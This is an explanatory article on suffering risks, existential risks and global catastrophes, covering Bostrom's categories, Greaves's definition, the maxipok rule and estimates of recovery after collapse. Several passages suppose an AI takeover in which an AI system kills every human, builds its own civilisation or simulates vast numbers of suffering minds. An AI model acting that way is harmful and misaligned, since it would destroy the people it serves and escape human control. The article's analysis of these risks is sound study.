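# Suffering risks, global catastrophes and the collapse of institutions

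## What suffering risks, existential risks and global catastrophes are

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks that the future will hold severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than there has ever been on Earth. The term belongs to a small field, combining ethics and long-term strategy, that studies how the coming centuries and millennia could go badly wrong and what people alive today can do about it. The field also uses two better-known terms. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk that humanity dies out, or that it survives but permanently loses most of its potential. A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm worldwide, whether or not it causes extinction.

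People in the field disagree about which of these dangers to prevent first. Some would start with extinction, which would end the whole human future. Others are more afraid that humanity, or something humanity has built, will survive and cause suffering on an enormous scale. Wars, pandemics and famines might also kill billions but leave survivors able to continue civilisation. Such a sub-extinction catastrophe could fade into history like the Black Death, or it could destroy the governments, treaties and moral habits that protect the survivors from something worse.

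### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly they affect each person (endurable or terminal), which gives six categories. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. At the local scale, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. At the global scale, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable. Risks that are both global and terminal are called existential risks, and their outcomes would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

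"Terminal" covers more than death. Bostrom's examples include permanent severe brain damage, a life sentence and the permanent enslavement of a people. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as "endurable" global risks because humanity could eventually recover from either, though many individuals and persecuted groups would not. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, attacks this as an unnecessarily high bar that relegates mass suffering to a lesser class of risk. The objection to the word is fair, since few people would call ten years of worldwide Nazism endurable, but Bostrom's distinction concerns permanence. The same empire would be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever bring it down. Writers on the long-term future call that condition lock-in, meaning that values, institutions or a distribution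 of power become nearly impossible to change.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom added categories to the grid. Scope now extended to "pan-generational" harms, which affect all or almost all future generations, and "crushing" replaced "terminal" as a severity label. A short-lived global tyranny counts as crushing in this version, but it is not an existential risk because it is brief. The axes also include two labels in brackets, "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity, the second for states much worse than death. Bostrom mentioned these as conceptual possibilities without exploring them further, and s-risks later occupied that part of the grid.

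The 2013 article also has four classes of existential risk. Bostrom measured them against "technological maturity", roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that a civilisation could reach:

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it gets there.
- *Permanent stagnation*: people survive but never get there, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover, or keeps collapsing.
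- *Flawed realisation*: humanity gets there in a form that is dismally and irreparably bad.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

A world that never rebuilds after a nuclear war would count as stagnation, and a technically mature civilisation full of misery would usually count as a flawed realisation.

### Human extinction, total extinction and the loss of a future

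In Bostrom's definitions, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life of any species, so "extinction" can refer to two events. Human extinction happens when no member of the human lineage remains, including descendant species and minds copied into computers. Total extinction happens when no intelligent life that began on Earth remains. A large enough asteroid might cause both. An AI system that killed every human and then built its own civilisation would cause only human extinction. So would a plague that killed every human, if another species later evolved high intelligence. Bostrom thought the evolution of such a species conceivable but far from certain in the billion or so years that Earth may stay habitable.

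The difference matters because an AI takeover would leave behind something that acts on the world and perhaps spreads through space. Bostrom described a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. The machines might instead be conscious and either flourish or suffer, or they might create other minds that suffer. After total extinction, nothing that started on Earth could bring about any of these outcomes.

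In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tries to define more exactly what all existential catastrophes have in common. Greaves starts with extinction but counts only premature extinction, because every species eventually dies out. The replacement of *Homo sapiens* by other beings also need not be a catastrophe if those beings are intelligent and sentient (able to feel). But a definition based on extinction leaves out a war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and a permanent world dictatorship under which most people live badly. Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

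In symbols, let $V$ be the value of how things turn out and $p$ the probabilities that present evidence supports. Let $p_C$ be those probabilities adjusted on the supposition that some event $C$ happens, and $p_X$ the same for immediate, painless human extinction. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V,p]-E[V,p_C] \;>\; \alpha\,\bigl(E[V,p]-E[V,p_X]\bigr)$$

where $E$ stands for expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The left side is what $C$ costs in expectation. The bracket on the right is what humanity's future is worth in expectation, and $\alpha$ is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent and thinks 50 would also be reasonable.

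Suppose a war leaves a 90 per cent chance of full recovery and a 10 per cent chance of a future worth nothing. Setting aside the deaths themselves, the war reduces the future's expected value by a tenth. On this test, that is well short of an existential catastrophe at either threshold, but it is as large a loss as a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Much of the argument about sub-extinction catastrophes is therefore about how likely recovery is and how good it would be.

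The formula also works only if the future is better than nothing in expectation. If it is worse, the bracket is negative, and even an event that changes nothing passes the test. Greaves explicitly assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad and notes that people who give strong priority to suffering over happiness may reject this assumption. They would need a different measure, though most would still want a term for a permanent totalitarian takeover.

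Another of Greaves's cases is relevant to any collapse or seizure of power. A dictatorship takes over the world, and AI technology makes it impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this, so everyone else remains hopeful. If the public later learned the truth, they would expect a much worse future, but the catastrophe would have been the takeover, not the discovery. Greaves therefore prefers to calculate $p_C$ by counterfactual imaging, which is based only on what an event would cause, not on what it would reveal. On this account, people could live through an existential catastrophe and reasonably believe that it was a temporary setback.

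### The definition of a suffering risk

Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers both extinction and futures of vast misery. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor called this unfortunate because, on many value systems, extinction is not the worst possible outcome. They credited the writer Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk". In his essay *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011, though Althaus and Gloor date it to 2013), Tomasik wrote that settling space would probably increase total suffering. Since many people want to settle space anyway, he recommended working to make an intergalactic future good if it comes, without opposing the people who want it.

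Most later writers quote the definition from Max Daniel's conference talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). Daniel defined an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly exceeding all that Earth has seen so far. This places s-risks at the largest scope and greatest severity on Bostrom's grid. Daniel used factory farming to illustrate severity. To show what an s-risk might look like, the talk described an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of a copied human mind by speeding up its time, so that it endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. This would be an s-risk only if there were a very large number of such victims. Daniel added that s-risks are not necessarily the first priority, even though they are the worst risks in scope and severity, because their probability and the chance of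 preventing them also matter.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since redefined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the expected future suffering that people can still influence. Gloor gives two reasons for the change. First, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants get occasional headaches might contain more total pain than all of Earth's history, and calling that future an s-risk put people off because it suggests that somebody ought to prevent it. Second, the older wording included risks too minor, by cosmic standards, to be a priority even for people who care most about suffering. The headache objection is weaker against Daniel's own version, which specified *severe* suffering, than against looser paraphrases.

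The new wording has a problem too, because whether an event qualifies now depends on how much suffering the future holds anyway, which nobody can forecast with any confidence. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds $10^{25}$ unhappy beings to a future with $10^{35}$ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. That number is enormous compared with Earth's past, but it could be large or small compared with the suffering one might expect across a settled galaxy. Both versions remain in use. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, uses the relative one, while Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes the version that compares with Earth so far and says that mixed futures, with many horrible lives and many fortunate ones, generally count.

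Few organisations work on s-risks. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, lists two that mainly research them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which appears in Daniel's talk under its earlier name, the Foundational Research Institute, concentrates on the safety of AI systems. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns in its introduction to the topic that humanity may gain the power to shape the entire universe and use that power irresponsibly. The Sentience Institute works on a related problem, how to get people to care about the suffering of more kinds of beings.

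### Where the categories overlap

Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks and then qualified the claim. If a quarter of the universe were filled with suffering and the rest with happiness, an s-risk would have come true. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could still regard humanity's potential as fulfilled, and on that view no existential catastrophe would have occurred. Someone who gives suffering much more weight would call the future ruined. The overlap between the two categories therefore depends partly on moral theory.

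Aird (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, warns against the common mistakes of treating s-risks as wholly separate from existential risks or as wholly contained in them. LessWrong's entry similarly notes that extinction and vast suffering can occur together or separately.

| | Vast suffering | No vast suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Human extinction** | An AI system kills everyone, then simulates many suffering alien civilisations | An asteroid several kilometres across kills everyone |
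| **Humans survive** | A stable world dictatorship keeps billions in slavery-like conditions for many generations | After a nuclear war a small population lives at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns |

The simulations example comes from LessWrong, the asteroid from Bostrom, the dictatorship from Aird and the failed recovery from Greaves. Aird's dictatorship is a borderline case, because billions of slaves on one planet would have to suffer for a very long time before their suffering far exceeded all past suffering, especially if the past suffering of animals counts. Suffering on a cosmic scale more plausibly involves settling other planets or running huge numbers of sentient minds on computers.

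Aird borrows a loose definition of global catastrophe from a 2008 book by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or caused $10 billion in damage would not qualify. A pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region escaped it. Bostrom and Ćirković deliberately left the range in between vague. The threshold is far lower than for existential catastrophe, so most imaginable global catastrophes would not be existential.

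Existential catastrophes need not be global catastrophes in this sense. The world might settle permanently into a single fundamentalist religion, or people might willingly replace themselves with machines that feel nothing, without a spike in deaths or economic losses at any point. Most people alive might approve. Aird's diagram therefore shows global, existential and suffering catastrophes as three overlapping circles, none of which contains another. Premature extinction lies inside both the global and existential circles. Vast suffering among animals or digital minds could begin without any human deaths, and a government that watched only for mass casualties would miss it.

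### How vast suffering could arise

The researcher Tobias Baumann sorts s-risks by cause. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, distinguishes three types.

*Incidental* s-risks arise when the most efficient way to achieve a goal also produces suffering. Whoever pursues the goal is indifferent to the suffering, or would prefer a painless method but not enough to accept a less efficient one. For example, an advanced AI system might simulate enormous numbers of minds to predict how other agents will behave, and those minds might be able to suffer. Factory farming causes suffering in the same way, since miserable conditions are the cheapest way to meet demand for animal products. Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has come true, because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today.

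*Agential* s-risks involve deliberate harm. Sadism and hatred are the familiar motives, but harm can be deliberate without either. In an escalating war, for example, one side might try to make the other yield by threatening the worst outcome it can cause, and then carry out the threat.

*Natural* s-risks arise without a powerful agent. If wild animals on many planets suffered from hunger, disease and predation as they do on Earth, that would be a natural s-risk. If humans had spread the animals there, it would be an incidental one. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since there is no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

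Baumann offers all these scenarios as informed guesses and suspects they may cover only a small fraction of the possibilities. Partly for that reason, s-risk researchers often look for *risk factors*, conditions that make a bad outcome more likely or more severe, such as conflict between great powers.

### Degrees of institutional failure

Institutional collapse is the breakdown of the bodies and rules that govern, keep the peace and enable cooperation. The term covers failures that differ greatly in severity. In democratic backsliding, an elected government weakens the courts, elections and press that hold it in check. A state loses capacity when it can no longer collect taxes, enforce laws or run basic services. International cooperation breaks down when treaties, alliances and common bodies stop restraining states, even if each state stays orderly at home. Civilisational collapse is much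 more severe. Population, or political and economic complexity, falls drastically almost everywhere and for a long time.

These are different kinds of event, and one can happen without the others. Germany lost its democracy in 1933 but kept a powerful state. Somalia lost its central government in 1991 while institutions elsewhere carried on. The difference matters for s-risks because a permanent world dictatorship needs strong institutions of a bad kind, whereas a world reduced to farming villages would lack the technology for suffering on a cosmic scale while it stayed that way. Collapse could still contribute to an s-risk later, through the values and rivalries of the people who rebuild. If the rebuilt world were lastingly worse than the one it replaced, that would be a *trajectory change*, a lasting change, not caused by extinction, in how good or bad the long-term future is.

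### Moral outlooks on the long term

How bad each of these outcomes is compared with the others depends on ethics as well as facts. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering. A view is downside-focused if its long-term priority is mainly to prevent very bad futures, and upside-focused if its long-term priority is mainly to secure very good ones.

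The last two labels describe what a view implies in practice, given what its holder expects of the future. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, will usually be upside-focused because they expect a long future to offer far more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If the same person came to believe that the future would be mostly misery and that little could be done to make it happy, their priorities would reverse without any change in their moral principles.

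## The view that preventing extinction comes first

The best-known argument for putting extinction first comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, since that war would kill billions and killing the survivors too would add only tens of millions of deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

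Parfit's main reason was how much time humanity may have left. Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so civilised history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. If a war spared 1 per cent of people, they could continue that history, but a war that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation from existing. Non-utilitarians can accept this argument too, because Parfit also counted the loss of all future art, science and moral progress. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad lists reasons that others have added, such as the end of every nation, culture and family, and the projects that would never be finished.

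Parfit's comparison assumes that the surviving 1 per cent recover. If they were certain to die out a century later, the difference between the two wars would be a few generations of human life rather than a billion years.

### The size of the future and the maxipok rule

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if civilisation spread to other stars, and how many of those potential lives would be lost with each year of delay. Delay would lose a huge number of lives, but far fewer than never spreading at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes less than 1 per cent of the available time. A utilitarian who adds up well-being across all lives should therefore accept such a delay to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

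The argument also works without space travel. Bostrom's 2013 article on existential risk includes a deliberately low estimate, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes $10^{16}$ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save $10^{8}$ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as saving a million people for certain would.

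Bostrom concluded from this that anyone trying to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He named this rule *maxipok*. Extinction is the clearest case of such a catastrophe, because it leaves no survivors whose prospects might or might not be bad enough to count.

Under maxipok, a war or pandemic that kills billions matters for the long term only if it leads to an existential catastrophe. To see what this assumes, let $q$ be the probability that the survivors rebuild an advanced civilisation. Let $w$ be the expected value of the rebuilt civilisation's future, as a fraction of what the future would have been worth without the disaster. If a failure to rebuild leaves a future worth roughly nothing, the disaster destroys a share

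$$L = 1 - qw$$

of the future's expected value. Extinction destroys all of it. If the survivors have a 99 per cent chance of rebuilding, and the new civilisation's prospects are just as good as the old one's, the disaster destroys 1 per cent, and extinction is a hundred times worse. If the new civilisation's prospects are a tenth worse, the loss rises to about 11 per cent. So the case for treating lesser catastrophes as secondary has two premises: survivors would very probably rebuild, and what they rebuilt would have much the same prospects.

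### When high risk makes the future smaller

Thorstad attacks an earlier step, the inference from a huge possible future to a huge payoff from reducing risk now. Suppose each century of human existence is worth $v$ and carries the same extinction risk $r$. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries, because humanity will probably not last much longer than that. Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk, $r$, by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks unchanged. The probability of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Survival is worth $v/r$, counting this century and everything after it, where $v$ is the value of one century. The expected gain is therefore $fv$, which does not depend on the level of risk. Even eliminating this century's risk would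 add only one century's worth of value.

If later centuries are better than earlier ones, preventing extinction is worth more, but a high risk of extinction in each century still limits its value. Thorstad lets value grow with the square of time and considers a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk. The cut is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and about five million times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.02 per cent. People who believe both that extinction is likely and that preventing it has astronomical value therefore need what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad doubts this hypothesis, but many people who put extinction first accept it, often because they expect humanity to learn to control its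 most dangerous technologies. The argument from the size of the future works only if they are right or if risk is already low.

### Whether the survivors would die out

In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez published an analysis of whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. Rodriguez asked only whether people would die out within about a generation. She left permanent stagnation and dystopia for later work.

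The analysis uses three imagined disasters, and Rodriguez gave her estimates in words such as "very unlikely", each standing for a range. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, sets out the numbers behind them:

| Disaster | Immediate deaths | Immediate survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None | Under 0.01% |
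| Nuclear war | 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure destroyed, severe cooling | 1–10% |
| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure destroyed, severe cooling | 10–30% |

Rodriguez doubted that the pandemic would bring civilisation down everywhere. If it did, she expected a violent struggle over food to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. After the worst of the three disasters, droughts, storms and disease might leave tens of thousands alive. She guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of immediate survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even with roads and climate intact.

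These numbers are so low partly because a species needs few members to continue. Rodriguez put the minimum at between 100 and 1,000 people and noted that 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Estimates of the minimum for large mammals often run into the thousands, but 800,000 is far above those too. Survivors could also live on tinned food and stored grain, and use existing fuel and tools, while they learned to farm or fish. These supplies would last longer if there were fewer survivors, though the food would eventually spoil.

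Untrained people sometimes starve in places where others live well. Rodriguez discussed the Franklin expedition, whose hundred-odd members died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But one or two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves without industry. She also found many of the tricks that would have saved lost explorers in a popular survival handbook.

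Her argument relies most on the survivors being scattered. If $n$ groups face independent dangers and each has a probability $p$ of dying out, all of them die out with probability $p^n$. If the 800,000 survivors of the worst disaster lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of every group dying out would be only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, that chance would be 45 per cent, but Rodriguez thought 99 per cent far too pessimistic for groups of that size. If each group's chance of dying out were 90 per cent, her upper limit, the chance of losing all 80 would be about 1 in 5,000.

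Rodriguez acknowledged that the argument's weak point is its assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a single shock that killed every group, such as a far worse winter than expected, extinction would be at least 5 per cent likely however many groups there were. She worried most about survivors crowded into one habitable region, for instance part of Australia, where a single disaster or attack could reach them all. She also spent only one to ten hours on each question, and called the result a first step.

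One commenter on Rodriguez's article thought extinction by this route even less likely than she did, arguing that if a plague killed half of humanity, food stocks per person would double and the survivors could abandon the worst half of the farmland. The commenter expected most of the extinction risk from war to come from future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of engineered germs and billions of drones that hunt down survivors. Another commenter replied that workers might refuse to leave home during such a plague, which could shut down power and industry. This commenter had concluded that soldiers could not replace them. That is a serious objection to the claim that civilisation would keep running, but only weak evidence that extinction is more likely.

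### Whether they would rebuild

Even if a few million farmers survived a catastrophe, they might live on for thousands of years without regaining industry, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed them. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez said her best guess was that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). Humans and their close ancestors lived through hundreds of thousands of years of natural hazards with much simpler tools, so another two thousand years would probably not drive them extinct.

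Regrowing the population would be the easy part of recovery. At the fastest growth on record, 2.2 per cent a year in the 1960s, a population rises tenfold in about a century. Rodriguez also used a slower rate, typical of farming societies, at which a tenfold rise takes around 240 years. Going from 800,000 people back to 8 billion requires four tenfold increases, which would take roughly 400 years at the fast rate and a little under 1,000 at the slow one.

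Technology is harder to predict. The survivors would know that engines, vaccines and electric power are possible, and they would have broken examples to take apart. Even a disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would leave many trained chemists alive. But Rodriguez pointed out that after the fall of Rome, people lived among concrete buildings for centuries without working out how to make more concrete. Small populations can also lose skills, because with few learners there may be nobody in the next generation as good as the best teacher in the last. Rodriguez still worried that if each new civilisation built new weapons and collapsed again, humanity might eventually run out of time.

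The economist Robin Hanson explains in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) that societies grow productive by accumulating many kinds of capital and matching them carefully to one another. A factory is little use without suppliers, a power station and people who know its machines. A big enough shock breaks these matches and discourages people from cooperating, so output can fall much further than the physical damage alone would suggest.

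Hanson adds that many kinds of disaster seem to follow a power law, in which the chance of a disaster killing more than $x$ people is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is one half, disasters ten times as deadly are only about three times rarer, so they account for about three times as much expected harm. Hanson thinks wars and earthquakes follow this sort of pattern, with most of the expected harm in events extreme enough to kill most people on Earth. Whether anyone would survive such an event depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand it. If they differ little, a shock slightly stronger than one that kills most people would kill everyone. Hanson therefore proposed refuges, and argued that one with as few as 100 permanent residents would noticeably improve humanity's chances.

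Neither Hanson nor Rodriguez had a case of worldwide industrial collapse to learn from, so any figure for the chance of rebuilding is a judgement. There are still fairly strong reasons to expect humanity to survive a disaster that leaves millions alive. The reasons to expect survivors to rebuild industry are weaker, because they rely on scattered examples and a guess about how fast people would relearn the skills needed.

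The more likely lesser disasters are, the smaller their long-term damage must be to justify putting extinction first. Grilo combined Rodriguez's guesses with forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus and estimated a 0.3 per cent chance that a nuclear war this century leads to extinction. The same forecasts imply an almost 10 per cent chance that nuclear war kills more than a tenth of humanity. This lesser catastrophe is about thirty times as likely as extinction, so it would matter as much overall if it destroyed about 3 per cent of the future's expected value. The forecasts are shaky (Grilo noticed that the forecast chance of losing 95 per cent of humanity to AI was higher than the chance of losing it to any cause at all). But even if the lesser catastrophe were only ten times as likely, people who put extinction first would need to show that its long-term damage is small, and a high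 chance of rebuilding is not enough if the rebuilt world has worse prospects.

### Does the future have only two likely values?

Bostrom had a reason to ignore such partial losses. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He also suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually move towards the best course. If so, a civilisation rebuilt after a war would either fail or eventually become about as excellent as one that never had the war.

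*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives this idea a precise form and rejects it. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Write $b$ for doing nothing and $x$ for some action. The action then changes the future's expected value by

$$(P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

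The left-hand term is the gain from making existential catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the gain from making a surviving civilisation better. Maxipok is safe to follow only if almost all the value of the best actions comes from the left-hand term.

The article gives an example in which reducing extinction risk lowers the expected value of the future. It imagines that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would permanently make civilisation more authoritarian, less diverse and 5 per cent less valuable. If a good future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 with no action and 0.95 with the world government. Maxipok still favours the government. The numbers are invented, and if the bioweapons carried a 10 per cent risk, the government would be the better choice. But the example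 shows that the right choice depends on the size of both effects, whereas maxipok is based only on the extinction risk.

To rule out such cases, a defender of this view needs a claim that the article calls *Dichotomy*. According to this claim, the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value, and no action can give it a value in between.

One defence of Dichotomy is Bostrom's idea of convergence, which holds that any society above some moral threshold will keep improving until it is nearly ideal. But people may learn what is right and not care, or may avoid learning it because they like their present aims. An immortal dictator could also produce almost any kind of society.

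Another defence assumes a limit to how good the world can be. If a peaceful solar system of a hundred billion happy people is already close to that limit, most surviving civilisations might reach it. But a matching limit to how bad the world can be is hard to believe, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. If the good is limited in this way and suffering is not, even a 1 in $10^{22}$ chance that somebody fills them all with misery would make humanity's survival worse than extinction in expectation.

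The last defence assumes that the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than nearly all the likely alternatives, so any civilisation that missed it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open whether this is true. Some people describe moments of joy they would give up years of life for, but few would trade ten years at their personal best for a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years at the highest possible peak.

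### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other, different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose people who would put resources to the best use control 30 per cent of them, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 30 per cent of the maximum, which is within the range that Dichotomy excludes. Raising that share to 31 per cent adds one hundredth of the maximum. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point adds only three thousandths, because the future it saves is worth 30 per cent of the maximum. Who holds power when people divide up space could therefore matter a great deal, even if no existential catastrophe occurs in either case. The same reasoning applies within a group if its members spend part of their wealth on themselves and part on mistaken ideals.

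A defender could reply that one power will probably take everything. That would remove the division between groups, but the result would still depend on what the winner wanted.

Moral uncertainty adds a simpler problem. Someone who gives Dichotomy and a smooth range of possible futures a 50 per cent probability each should expect something between the two, which is not a dichotomy. An action that makes a surviving civilisation better would still have half the expected value it would have if the smooth range were certain, and that may be plenty.

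The obvious reply is that more is at stake if Dichotomy is true. If the best futures would be a thousand times better on that hypothesis, it should dominate the decision even at a modest probability. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that this reasoning has no natural stopping point, since on other views the best use of resources is a hundred thousand or even ten billion times better than most others. Unless the probabilities shrink as fast as the stakes grow, the most extreme hypothesis will always determine the decision, and the expected value may not even be finite. There is also no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. The argument from divided resources avoids that difficulty, because it applies even to someone who is certain that the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest. It is the harder of the two arguments to answer.

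### The claim that everything else washes out

Defenders can give up Dichotomy and argue instead that the effects of what people do now fade with time. A future could in principle have any value, but nothing people do now, short of dying out, will affect its value a million years from now. Dictatorships fall, borders move and moral views change. On this view, extinction is the only event whose effects cannot fade. If this is right, it also supplies the missing support for the claim that a rebuilt civilisation would have the same prospects, because the damage from a war in this century would be gone long before most future people lived.

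This is a better defence of preventing extinction than of maxipok. If only extinction lasts, a permanent dictatorship is not really possible, so there is no long-term reason to work against one. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the priority would then be to prevent total extinction, which an AI takeover would not cause. AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right goals, would no longer come first. Few people who put existential risk first would welcome that. They usually believe that some outcomes short of total extinction would last forever, so they need a reason why only drastic changes can last.

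The wash-out claim has some historical support, since no past regime has lasted more than a small fraction of the time at stake. But that record is weaker evidence about a century in which advanced AI or space settlement might fix values and institutions in place. The Forethought article rates this as at least as likely as extinction. Its estimate is a judgement not based on a calculation, so a defender of putting extinction first can reasonably put the chance lower. To treat lesser catastrophes as secondary, though, a defender has to put it very low or show that a catastrophe would not change which values and institutions became permanent. Nick Beckstead, who had argued against Bostrom's rule in 2013, wrote in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that a severe enough catastrophe could put civilisation on a worse long-term course even if humanity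 survived it.

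## The view that lesser catastrophes can also ruin the long-term future

In the GiveWell article, Beckstead agreed with Bostrom that what matters most is whether civilisation eventually achieves a large part of its potential, but he denied that this makes extinction the only disaster worth much attention. The article defends the funding policy of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making project then attached to GiveWell, which worked on disasters that might kill a large share of humanity as well as those that might kill everyone.

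Beckstead sorted disasters by death toll alone. A *level 1 event* is a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic. A *level 2 event* causes human extinction. An example is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. He avoided the term "existential risk" because he wanted to ask whether a level 1 event might count as one. People with a "level 2 focus" work almost exclusively on preventing extinction. Beckstead argued for a "dual focus", which gives serious weight to both levels.

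Beckstead argued that level 1 events are much more likely than level 2 events for almost every known danger, with AI as the possible exception, and that civilisation might never fully recover from a level 1 event. He called the probability of such a failure to recover fully highly uncertain, but guessed that full recovery was significantly more likely than not. From these premises, he judged that the long-term risk from level 1 events was at least roughly as large as the risk from level 2 events.

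### The arithmetic of the dual focus

Beckstead gave no probabilities, and nobody has measured the chance that civilisation would never fully recover from a level 1 event. The comparison with extinction depends on that chance, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a level 1 event this century and a 5 per cent chance that civilisation never fully recovers from it. Level 1 events then have a 0.5 per cent chance of ruining the long-term future. If the chance of direct extinction is 0.3 per cent, level 1 events are the bigger danger. But if the chance of never recovering is only 0.5 per cent, they contribute 0.05 per cent, a sixth of the risk from extinction.

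The earlier break-even calculation for nuclear war applies to any danger. Let $P_1$ be the probability of a level 1 event that leaves survivors, $P_2$ the probability of extinction, and $d$ the average share of the future's expected value that a level 1 event destroys. Level 1 events matter more in total if

$$d > \frac{P_2}{P_1}.$$

The share $d$ includes partial losses, as $1 - qw$ did earlier. If the chance of rebuilding is 95 per cent and prospects after rebuilding are 5 per cent worse, $d$ is nearly 10 per cent. With the same 10 per cent chance of a level 1 event, the expected loss is about 1 per cent of the future's value, more than three times the loss from a 0.3 per cent chance of extinction.

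Someone choosing what to work on also needs to know which disaster they are more likely to prevent. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, which introduces calculators for such comparisons, gives an example in which a nuclear war would reduce humanity's chance of ever settling other stars by 51 per cent. In that case, someone twice as likely to prevent the war as to prevent extinction through an AI takeover should work on preventing the war, even if it had almost no chance of killing everyone. Beckstead argued that it may also be easier to win broad support for preventing level 1 events, because most people consider them more likely.

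### How much more likely lesser catastrophes are

The first premise is easier to check, at least against expert opinion. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best guesses of participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 about disasters before 2100. The median guess was a 10 per cent chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a billion people and a 1 per cent chance that they would cause extinction. For the worst natural pandemic, the figures were 5 per cent and 0.05 per cent. For superintelligent AI, both figures were 5 per cent, which may mean that participants thought an AI system able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. The median for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

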